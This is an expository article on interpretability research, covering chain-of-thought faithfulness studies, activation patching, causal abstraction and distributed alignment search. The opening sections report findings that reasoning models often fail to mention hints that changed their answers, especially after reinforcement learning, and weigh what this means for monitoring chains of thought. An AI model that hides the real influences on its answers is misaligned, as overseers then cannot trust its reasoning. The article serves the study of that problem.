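Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. It usually reads like an explanation, but it contains no claims about neurons or features that researchers could check against activations. They therefore plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question once, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count it as influenced by the hint and compute

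$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length and apparent thoroughness are poor evidence that a chain reports what influenced the answer. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, their chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

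Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints included an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, one the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation, and one supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate barely depended on the model's size.

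Models acknowledged the hint about the supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time, the one about the professor 53.9%, and the one about the stolen answer key 79.4%. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models acknowledge suspicious influences more often than ordinary ones, a test that uses only suspicious hints will overstate how much they disclose.

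DeepSeek-R1 is in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates therefore don't show that reasoning became more honest between the two studies.

Changing the judge alone can change the results substantially. Young also classified the same cases by searching for keywords and sending the unclear ones to a panel of three other models. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. An acknowledgement rate is hard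 to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what counted as an acknowledgement.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives only a letter doesn't include reasons.

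Tests that plant a hint check only whether the chain of thought mentions it. A chain that mentioned the hint but misdescribed everything else the model did would still count as faithful. Young describes work in which Lanham and colleagues intervened on the chain itself, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

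An incomplete account can still be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that overseers can learn a lot from chains of thought that don't exactly match the internal computation, as long as the text correlates with the behaviour they want to detect. This is a good reason to monitor chains of thought, but we can't assume that a chain with nothing suspicious in it lists every cause of the model's behaviour.

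### Training a model to describe its own computation

Models may be able to learn to report causes reliably, even if they don't do so on their own. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on tens of thousands of examples whose correct answers came from interpretability procedures. They call the model that writes the explanation the explainer, and the model it describes the target.

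The researchers set three tasks, and in two of them the correct answers come from the results of interventions. In the activation patching task, they give the target a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and insert an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's next word changes, and to what. In the input ablation task, they give the target a multiple-choice question followed by a line such as "Hint: B", and the explainer has to predict how the target's answer would change without the hint.

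Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the target and compared a trained copy of it, a trained Llama-3.1-8B and an untrained Qwen3-8B. The figures are percentages, except the change-or-no-change figures, which are F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Task and measure | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching: whole answer right | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching: change or no change | 80.2 | 73.9 | 24.4 |
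| Patching: new output right | 71.0 | 65.4 | 18.8 |
| Hint removal: whole answer right | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hint removal: change or no change | 87.0 | 70.5 | 44.4 |
| Hint removal: new output right | 90.6 | 71.6 | 35.3 |

The hint results bear directly on the planted-hint studies. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the hints so that about half of them made a difference. After training, the model was usually right about whether the hint mattered. Li and colleagues also write that Chen and colleagues found no model would ever report using a hint, which is a stronger claim than the rates of 25% and 39% that Young gives would support.

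In the remaining task, the explainer described what activates a feature, and its descriptions were compared with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. These labels describe inputs, so an explainer could learn to reproduce them perfectly without being able to describe a feature's effect. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a trained copy of the same model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the existing labels, while copying the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5. Li and colleagues also scored both sets of labels by simulation. The explainer's labels had a correlation of 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.43 for the labels it had learned from. They attribute the difference to noise in the original labels.

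Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own internals, so a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can explain it. Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than two other models did. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same features, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Llama-3.1-8B also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final agreement score with 0.8% of the training data, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

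But two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1, about the same as the target itself. Having similar activations seems to be what helps. Li and colleagues support this reading with an experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose descriptions of ordinary activations improved 2.7-fold when they first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into that model's format. This similarity is useful in practice, but it is a weaker finding than the phrase "privileged access" suggests.

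The gap between Qwen and Llama was widest on the hint task, where the explainer receives only text, not activations. A copy of Qwen3-8B may succeed there by working out how it would answer the question without the hint. It would then correctly predict the causal effect of an input without using any knowledge of the model's internal mechanism.

The trained explainers answer fixed types of question about an intervention that someone else has specified. Li and colleagues did not test whether this training makes a model mention hints unprompted in its ordinary reasoning, or whether it helps with types of question absent from the training data. The explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, which stays fixed, so even the best results concern a model describing an earlier version of itself. Li and colleagues recommend checking such descriptions against more rigorous techniques, such as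 experiments on the model itself, when the stakes are high.

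## What does intervention add to a mechanistic account?

Experiments on a model's internals can check a description of the model because they change the parts the description refers to. Philosophers of science were asking what such experiments establish before they were run on language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanisms became a major topic in the field around 2000, mostly through case studies from twentieth-century biology.

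### Which parts belong to a mechanism

In the best-known definition, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one (quoted in Franklin-Hall, 2016, *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*). For a language model, the starting condition is the prompt, the finishing condition is the set of next-token scores, and the entities might be attention heads and MLP layers.

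This definition doesn't settle which parts belong. A beating heart makes a noise, for example, but the noise doesn't move blood. In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) extended this idea into a test for which parts belong to a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises his view as holding that a component belongs if it is part of the whole and the two are mutually manipulable. Intervening on the component must change the overall behaviour, and intervening on the behaviour must change the component.

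Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain attention head helps a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If the researcher is right, the head's activity should change when the prompt doesn't call for a city, and the completion should change when the head is altered. Recording the head's activity can test the first prediction, but testing the second requires an intervention.

Baumgartner and Casini objected to mutual manipulability in 2017 on the grounds that nobody can manipulate a whole independently of its parts. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, objected that the relation is symmetrical, whereas explanation should run in one direction. Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that manipulation experiments are a source of evidence, and that a part is relevant because of its "causal betweenness",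 its place in the causal path from start to finish. This version suits language models, because a model computes its activations after it receives the prompt and before it produces an output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call these intermediate causes mediators.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) build causation into their definition of mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation must meet four conditions:

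- **Model-level:** it concerns the neural network, not the surrounding system of tools and prompts.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes step by step from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible evidence would count against it.

The claim that "these heads contribute to fluency" is hard to falsify because almost any result would fit it. A single experiment could refute a more specific claim, such as that copying a head's output from a prompt about the Colosseum will change the model's answer from *Paris* to *Rome*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers can repeat experiments perfectly and intervene anywhere in the network, which few natural scientists can do, so they have little reason to leave such a claim untested.

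In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that there is one correct way to divide up a network, which the ontic condition might seem to imply. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and interpretability researchers may likewise need to study attention heads for one purpose and whole layers for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for.

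### Activation patching step by step

The standard experiment for finding the parts that matter is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. **Clean run:** give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
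3. **Patched run:** give it "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched model's output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something relevant to the difference between the prompts. Researchers repeat the patched run for every head or layer and plot the results. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, does this for every token position in every layer.

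A common score is the logit difference, $LD = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Take an invented case in which the clean score is 3, the corrupted score is −1 and the patched score is 2. Then

$$R = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

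"Paris" is about 20 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean model. In the corrupted model, "Rome" is nearly 3 times as likely as "Paris", and in the patched model, "Paris" is again more likely, by about 7 to 1.

A positive score doesn't always mean that the component carries the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that only damages the model also lowers the logit of the wrong answer. In the example, a patch that left the model with no preference between the cities would give a logit difference of 0, which counts as 25% recovery. They recommend checking each answer's logit separately. They still prefer logit difference to probability, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

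The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Zeroing an activation disrupts everything it contributes to, including information that the text is in English or concerns a location. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any component that does the same job for both, however important that component is. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre to find where the model handles the landmark, translating the prompt into Italian to find where it represents the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" to find where it selects the attribute to recall.

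### Removing and restoring components

The three runs above restore a clean activation to a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, by inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to keep it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers, uses the same interpretation.

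Two attention heads may both carry the right information in the clean run and both lack it in the corrupted run. They form an OR gate if either head is enough for the model, and an AND gate if the model needs both.

| Heads with the right information | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both (clean run) | Right answer | Right answer |
| One | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Neither (corrupted run) | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

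Restoring one head to the corrupted run and removing one head from the clean run both lead to the middle row, but the researcher compares the first result with the corrupted run and the second with the clean run. With the OR gate, restoring either head corrects the answer and removing either leaves it correct, so each head looks sufficient but not necessary. With the AND gate, restoring either head fails to correct the answer and removing either makes it wrong, so each head looks necessary but not sufficient.

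Removing components one at a time misses redundant heads, and restoring them one at a time misses heads that work jointly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, therefore recommends restoring components to find redundant (OR) arrangements and removing them to find joint (AND) ones. Removing two redundant heads together would also expose them, but a researcher would have to search the 10,296 pairs formed by GPT-2-small's 144 heads, and the redundant group might contain three or more heads.

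The order of the components also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, removing any of these pieces breaks the completion. The neuron is the only piece that brings it back when restored alone, because its saved activation already includes the results of everything upstream. A restored component can therefore score 100% even if it only passes on what earlier components computed, and several components in one chain can each score 100%.

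Path patching changes the information that one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the model alone. A researcher can use it to distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that affects it only through a later component.

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. To confirm a proposed circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside it. If the behaviour survives across varied prompts, the circuit is sufficient. It may still contain components that the model doesn't need, and another circuit might pass the same test.

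### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, association, intervention and counterfactual, to specify which claims an experiment supports. Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. The paper's main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request unless a prompt designed to get round its training (a jailbreak) makes it comply.

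| Level | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
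| Counterfactual | Would a given change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The change would work on other prompts |

If $h$ stands for the activations and $y$ for whether the model refuses, then $h$ is associated with refusal when $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. In an intervention, the researcher replaces $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and examines $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$. This can differ from $p(y \mid h = \tilde{h})$ because an earlier layer might detect harmful content and pass the information along separate routes to $h$ and to the output. Then $h$ would predict refusal perfectly, but changing it would have no effect.

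The counterfactual level concerns a single observed run. Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer the background factors behind what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step. This seems too strict for a narrow claim about one run, because the prompt and weights fully determine a model's logits. There are no hidden factors to infer, and rerunning the prompt with one activation changed shows what the logits would have been. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Their caution is better founded for claims about concepts, such as the claim that a model would have complied "had it not recognised the request as harmful". To support that claim, a researcher must know which activations encode that recognition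 and what values they would otherwise have taken.

Joshi and colleagues also class necessity as a counterfactual claim, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda treat removal as a test of necessity. Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define "necessary". Removing a head can show that the model fails on the tested prompts when a particular value replaces the head's output, but it can't rule out that another arrangement would have worked. Even so, they endorse testing both directions as a practical step.

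Papers often use stronger wording than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims used language that could suggest a higher level than the method reached. Typically, a paper reported a patching result with a verb such as "encodes" or called its finding "the circuit". The figure is rough, because Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications and agreement among seven language models was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Counting conventional phrases more leniently reduced the share to 47.0%. The study measured how a reader might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

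### When other components compensate

Removing a component may cause later ones to compensate. In the best-known case, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2-small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They found that certain attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they disabled a name mover, a backup head that normally did little took over.

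Mueller and colleagues give the usual measure of a component's importance, its indirect effect. It is the change in a score $m$ on input $x$ when an experimenter replaces the component's natural value $z_1$ with another value $z_2$:

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues on the "Hydra effect", in which backup components replaced about 70% of what was lost when a component was removed. If the normal score is 3 and a head contributes 2 of it, removing the head would take away 2 and the backups would restore 1.4 at that rate. The score would fall only to 2.4, so the indirect effect would be 0.6.

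Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer who plans to delete the head needs to know that the score will fall by 0.6. Someone explaining the model's ordinary answer needs to know that the head contributed 2, because the backup heads weren't doing its work when the model gave that answer. Researchers can estimate the head's direct contribution without removing anything, since the logit difference is roughly a sum of what the components write to the residual stream. That estimate leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

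Some heads also lower the score for the right answer, so removing them raises it. This makes a recovery percentage misleading for a whole circuit. If helpful components add 6 to the score and harmful ones subtract 2, the net effect is 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful one would also score 4, so it would appear to explain the full effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

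### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can break a model by putting it in a state it would never reach on its own. Imagine a unit that is at +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones. Replacing its value with its average sets it to 0, which may never occur otherwise, and later layers may respond to 0 in ways that reveal nothing about how they handle singular or plural. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes models too far from activations they could actually have. This is a reason to use activations from another real input instead.

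Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of corruption matters by comparing adding large random noise to the model's representation of the key words with replacing those words with similar ones, such as one landmark with another. They applied both methods to GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an influential earlier claim that such models recall facts in their early-middle layers. With replaced words, the peak was hardly noticeable. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise.

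On the task with John and Mary, adding noise and replacing words picked out different sets of heads in GPT-2-small. Noise even made one first-layer head appear to hurt the model, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda saw that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, and they take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing words gave the more concentrated effects. They don't dismiss all results obtained with noise, but they recommend replacing words because the model then processes an ordinary sentence in the corrupted run.

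The patched run is still not natural. After the patch, one component holds information about the Eiffel Tower while its neighbours hold information about the Colosseum, a combination that may not arise from any real prompt. A patch can also have an effect by activating a route the model doesn't normally use, so matched controls are needed.

### What a list of important components leaves out

Suppose these precautions succeed and patching identifies an MLP layer that restores "Paris" in the Colosseum prompt. The layer might supply the landmark's city, or it might supply the landmark's country, which later layers turn into the name of the capital. Both rules give the right answers for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and both predict that the patch will restore "Paris", so a recovery of 75%, or even 100%, doesn't show which rule the model uses.

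Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The list of components gives locations and effect sizes but no steps, so it isn't specific enough to meet or fail the stronger standard.

Patching alone also gives little guidance about new inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the range of prompts tested, and Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that proved brittle when the inputs changed. The city rule and the capital rule, by contrast, make predictions about untested landmarks. If a researcher patches the layer's activation from a prompt about the Sagrada Família into the Colosseum run, the city rule predicts a shift towards "Barcelona" and the capital rule predicts a shift towards "Madrid". Interchange interventions extend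 this test to a whole symbolic model, but researchers must first propose its rules.

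## How can a symbolic description be tested by intervention?

Researchers test larger descriptions the same way they test the city rule and the capital rule. They write the description as a causal model, state which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables, and make the same change in the causal model and the network. If the description is right, the network will give the output that the causal model predicts.

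### What causal abstraction requires

A symbolic description is a causal abstraction of the network when all of these predictions succeed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this relation by treating the description and the network as two causal models. Each model has variables, the values they can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. The description is the high-level model $H$, and the network is the low-level model $L$, whose variables are individual activations.

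An alignment map connects the two models:

- It gives each high-level variable $X$ its own set of activations, $\Pi_X$. These sets don't overlap, and the description ignores any activations left over.
- For each $X$, a function $\pi_X$ translates the values of those activations into a value of $X$. It might read the state (0.3, −1.2) of two neurons as "S1 = 4".

Together, these functions translate a state of the whole network into a state of the symbolic model. Call this translation $\tau$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way, so that forcing the two neurons to (0.3, −1.2) becomes forcing S1 to 4. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

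$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

where $L_i$ is the state that the network reaches under the intervention, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state that the symbolic model reaches under the translated one. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the symbolic model, and must arrive at the same state either way.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. The researchers built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four neurons for each check. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to copy the values of one check's neurons from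 one input's run into another's. They used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

The algorithm ignores some of the network's neurons, treats four others as a single variable, and reduces their continuous values to "true" or "false". How far to merge values depends on what causes the effect. In an example the paper takes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

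### Two accounts of the same sum

An interchange intervention can show whether the three-number adder starts by adding the first two numbers or the last two. Ordinary tests can't, because both orders give the same output for every input. In the Stanford AI Lab post's example, the base input is (1, 3, 5), for which the network outputs 9, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which it outputs 15. The researcher patches one neuron's value from the source run into the base run. If the neuron carries the sum of the first two numbers, its value changes from 4 to 9, and the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. If it carries the sum of the last two, its value changes from 8 to 11, and the output should be 1 + 11 = 12.

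Other possibilities lead to other predictions:

| What the neuron carries | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 3 + 5 | 9 |
| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 | 10 |
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 1 + 11 | 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 9 + 5 | 14 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 15 |

An output of 12 would rule out the first account without establishing the second, because a neuron that carries only the first number would also produce 12. With a different source, (4, 5, 7), the output is still 12 if the neuron carries the first number, but 13 if it carries the sum of the last two. One swap can refute a description, but supporting one takes many swaps, using inputs chosen so that the rival accounts predict different outputs. In the lecture slides *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*,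 Geiger calls the design of these inputs essential for uncovering complex algorithms.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Causal abstraction either holds or doesn't, and a trained language model will rarely satisfy it perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the symbolic model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[L_{Z \leftarrow z(s_i)}(b_i) = H_{X \leftarrow x(s_i)}(b_i)\right]$$

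Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source of swap $i$, $Z$ is the group of activations that supposedly carries the variable $X$, and $z(s_i)$ and $x(s_i)$ are the values of $Z$ and $X$, respectively, on the source. If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a network decides whether three numbers add up to more than 10, and a researcher thinks a group of neurons encodes the sum of the first two. The eight swaps below are invented.

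| Base | Source | Answer before the swap | Predicted answer | Network's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | no | yes | yes |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | yes | no | no |
| 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 9 | no | no | no |
| 6, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 2, 8 | 1, 1, 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 2, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 9 | no | no | no |
| 5, 1, 2 | 6, 4, 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 7, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 2 | yes | yes | no |

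The network matches the prediction in six of the eight rows, so the accuracy is 75%. But in four rows the predicted answer is the same as the answer before the swap. Swapping neurons that had nothing to do with the task would leave every answer unchanged and score 50%. A network that always answered "yes" would also score 50%. The accuracy of 75% is halfway between this baseline and a perfect score. Eight swaps are too few to trust this result, because coin flips would match at least six predictions about one time in seven.

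The choice of swaps can inflate the score. If the researcher had used only the four rows in which the answer should stay the same, irrelevant neurons would have scored 100%.

### Distributed alignment search

So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows which neurons to swap. In a language model, a variable may be spread across many neurons that also carry other variables, in which case no set of whole neurons will isolate it.

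Suppose the adder stores S1 and the third number $w$ in two neurons as

$$n_1 = 0.8\,S1 + 0.6\,w, \qquad n_2 = -0.6\,S1 + 0.8\,w$$

The two neurons have the values 6.2 and 1.6 for the base (1, 3, 5), and 10.8 and −0.6 for the source (4, 5, 6). Swapping the first neuron makes the network output 15.44, and swapping the second makes it output 8.56. Neither is the predicted 14, although the network contains S1 exactly. The researcher can recover S1 by rotating the coordinates, since $0.8\,n_1 - 0.6\,n_2 = S1$. Swapping this combination while keeping the base's combination for $w$ sets the neurons to 10.2 and −1.4, and the network outputs 14.

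Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the $k$ rotated directions that carry the variable, and $P = A^\top A$, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{source}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

The first term takes the variable from the source, and the second keeps everything else from the base. Geiger describes the training roughly as follows:

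1. Freeze the network's weights and start with random directions at one place in the network.
2. Choose a base and a source, and run the symbolic model with the variable swapped to get a target answer.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the network, along the current directions.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that the target answer becomes more probable, and repeat with new pairs.

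The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training, and must also choose the number of directions, $k$. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separately with several values of $k$ and keeping the best.

The original DAS paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reports perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables: whether two objects are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". The researchers could split the entailment representation into representations of the individual words, but they could not split the equality representation in this way. The alignment for entailment was therefore perfect even though the network had stored the identities of the words, which determine the answer, rather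 than entailment as a single fact.

### How Alpaca checked a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this method to a large general-purpose language model: Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so trying every possible $k$ would have taken thousands of training runs for each place in the network. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns $k$ together with the rotation.

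The researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote four symbolic models that would each solve the task perfectly, and searched for each model's variables at several token positions in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. For comparison, they repeated the swaps with random rotations.

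| Account | Variable swapped | Best accuracy | Random rotation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Range | The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca compares the price with each limit. The first two accounts are compatible, since the lower-limit account describes only one of the two comparisons. These accounts' scores can exceed Alpaca's accuracy on the task because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

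A search with 16.8 million adjustable numbers might find a rotation that works by accident, so Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The search found alignments that scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but these scored 0% when the researchers changed the instructions or the inputs. The alignments in Alpaca scored much higher after such changes. One trained on a range of $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. Another scored 0.83 after the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and 0.83 again when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

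Wu and colleagues also tested the account with both limits on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Accuracy fell to 0.71, but the best locations were largely the same. They suggest that Alpaca was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.

A failed search for a variable is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues therefore don't treat a low score as proof that the variable is absent.

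### Training a network to fit the description

DAS keeps the network fixed and looks for the variable. Interchange intervention training does the opposite: the researcher decides in advance where the variable should be and trains the network to put it there. In a simple version, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong answers to ordinary inputs, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$ penalises outputs after a swap that differ from the symbolic model's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the Stanford AI Lab post's example, the adder has to output 9 for (1, 3, 5), and also 14 for the same input when a chosen neuron has its value from (4, 5, 6). A network that added the last two numbers first would pass the first requirement and fail the second.

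This training has practical uses. The Stanford AI Lab post describes causal proxy models, some of which use it to place real-world concepts in specific parts of a network. They had the best results at the time on the CEBaB benchmark for explanation methods. They also did well on the underlying task, so the post suggests deploying them in place of the models they were meant to explain. In another experiment, adding a swap objective during training helped a small language model imitate a larger one.

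The result is a new network, and an explanation of it may not apply to the old one. A bank could train its next loan model so that a known group of activations carries only employment history. That would make future decisions easier to audit but would not explain why the previous model refused an applicant. The bank would also need to run swap tests on inputs outside the training data, because the training only rewards agreement on the swaps it includes.

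### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to choose their own tasks and measures for evaluating new methods, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has fixed tasks, fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. It uses four small models: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. The benchmark has separate tracks for circuits and causal variables.

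The circuit track measures how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. Let $f(C_k)$ be the share of the model's behaviour that survives when only a fraction $k$ of its connections stay intact. One of the two scores is

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

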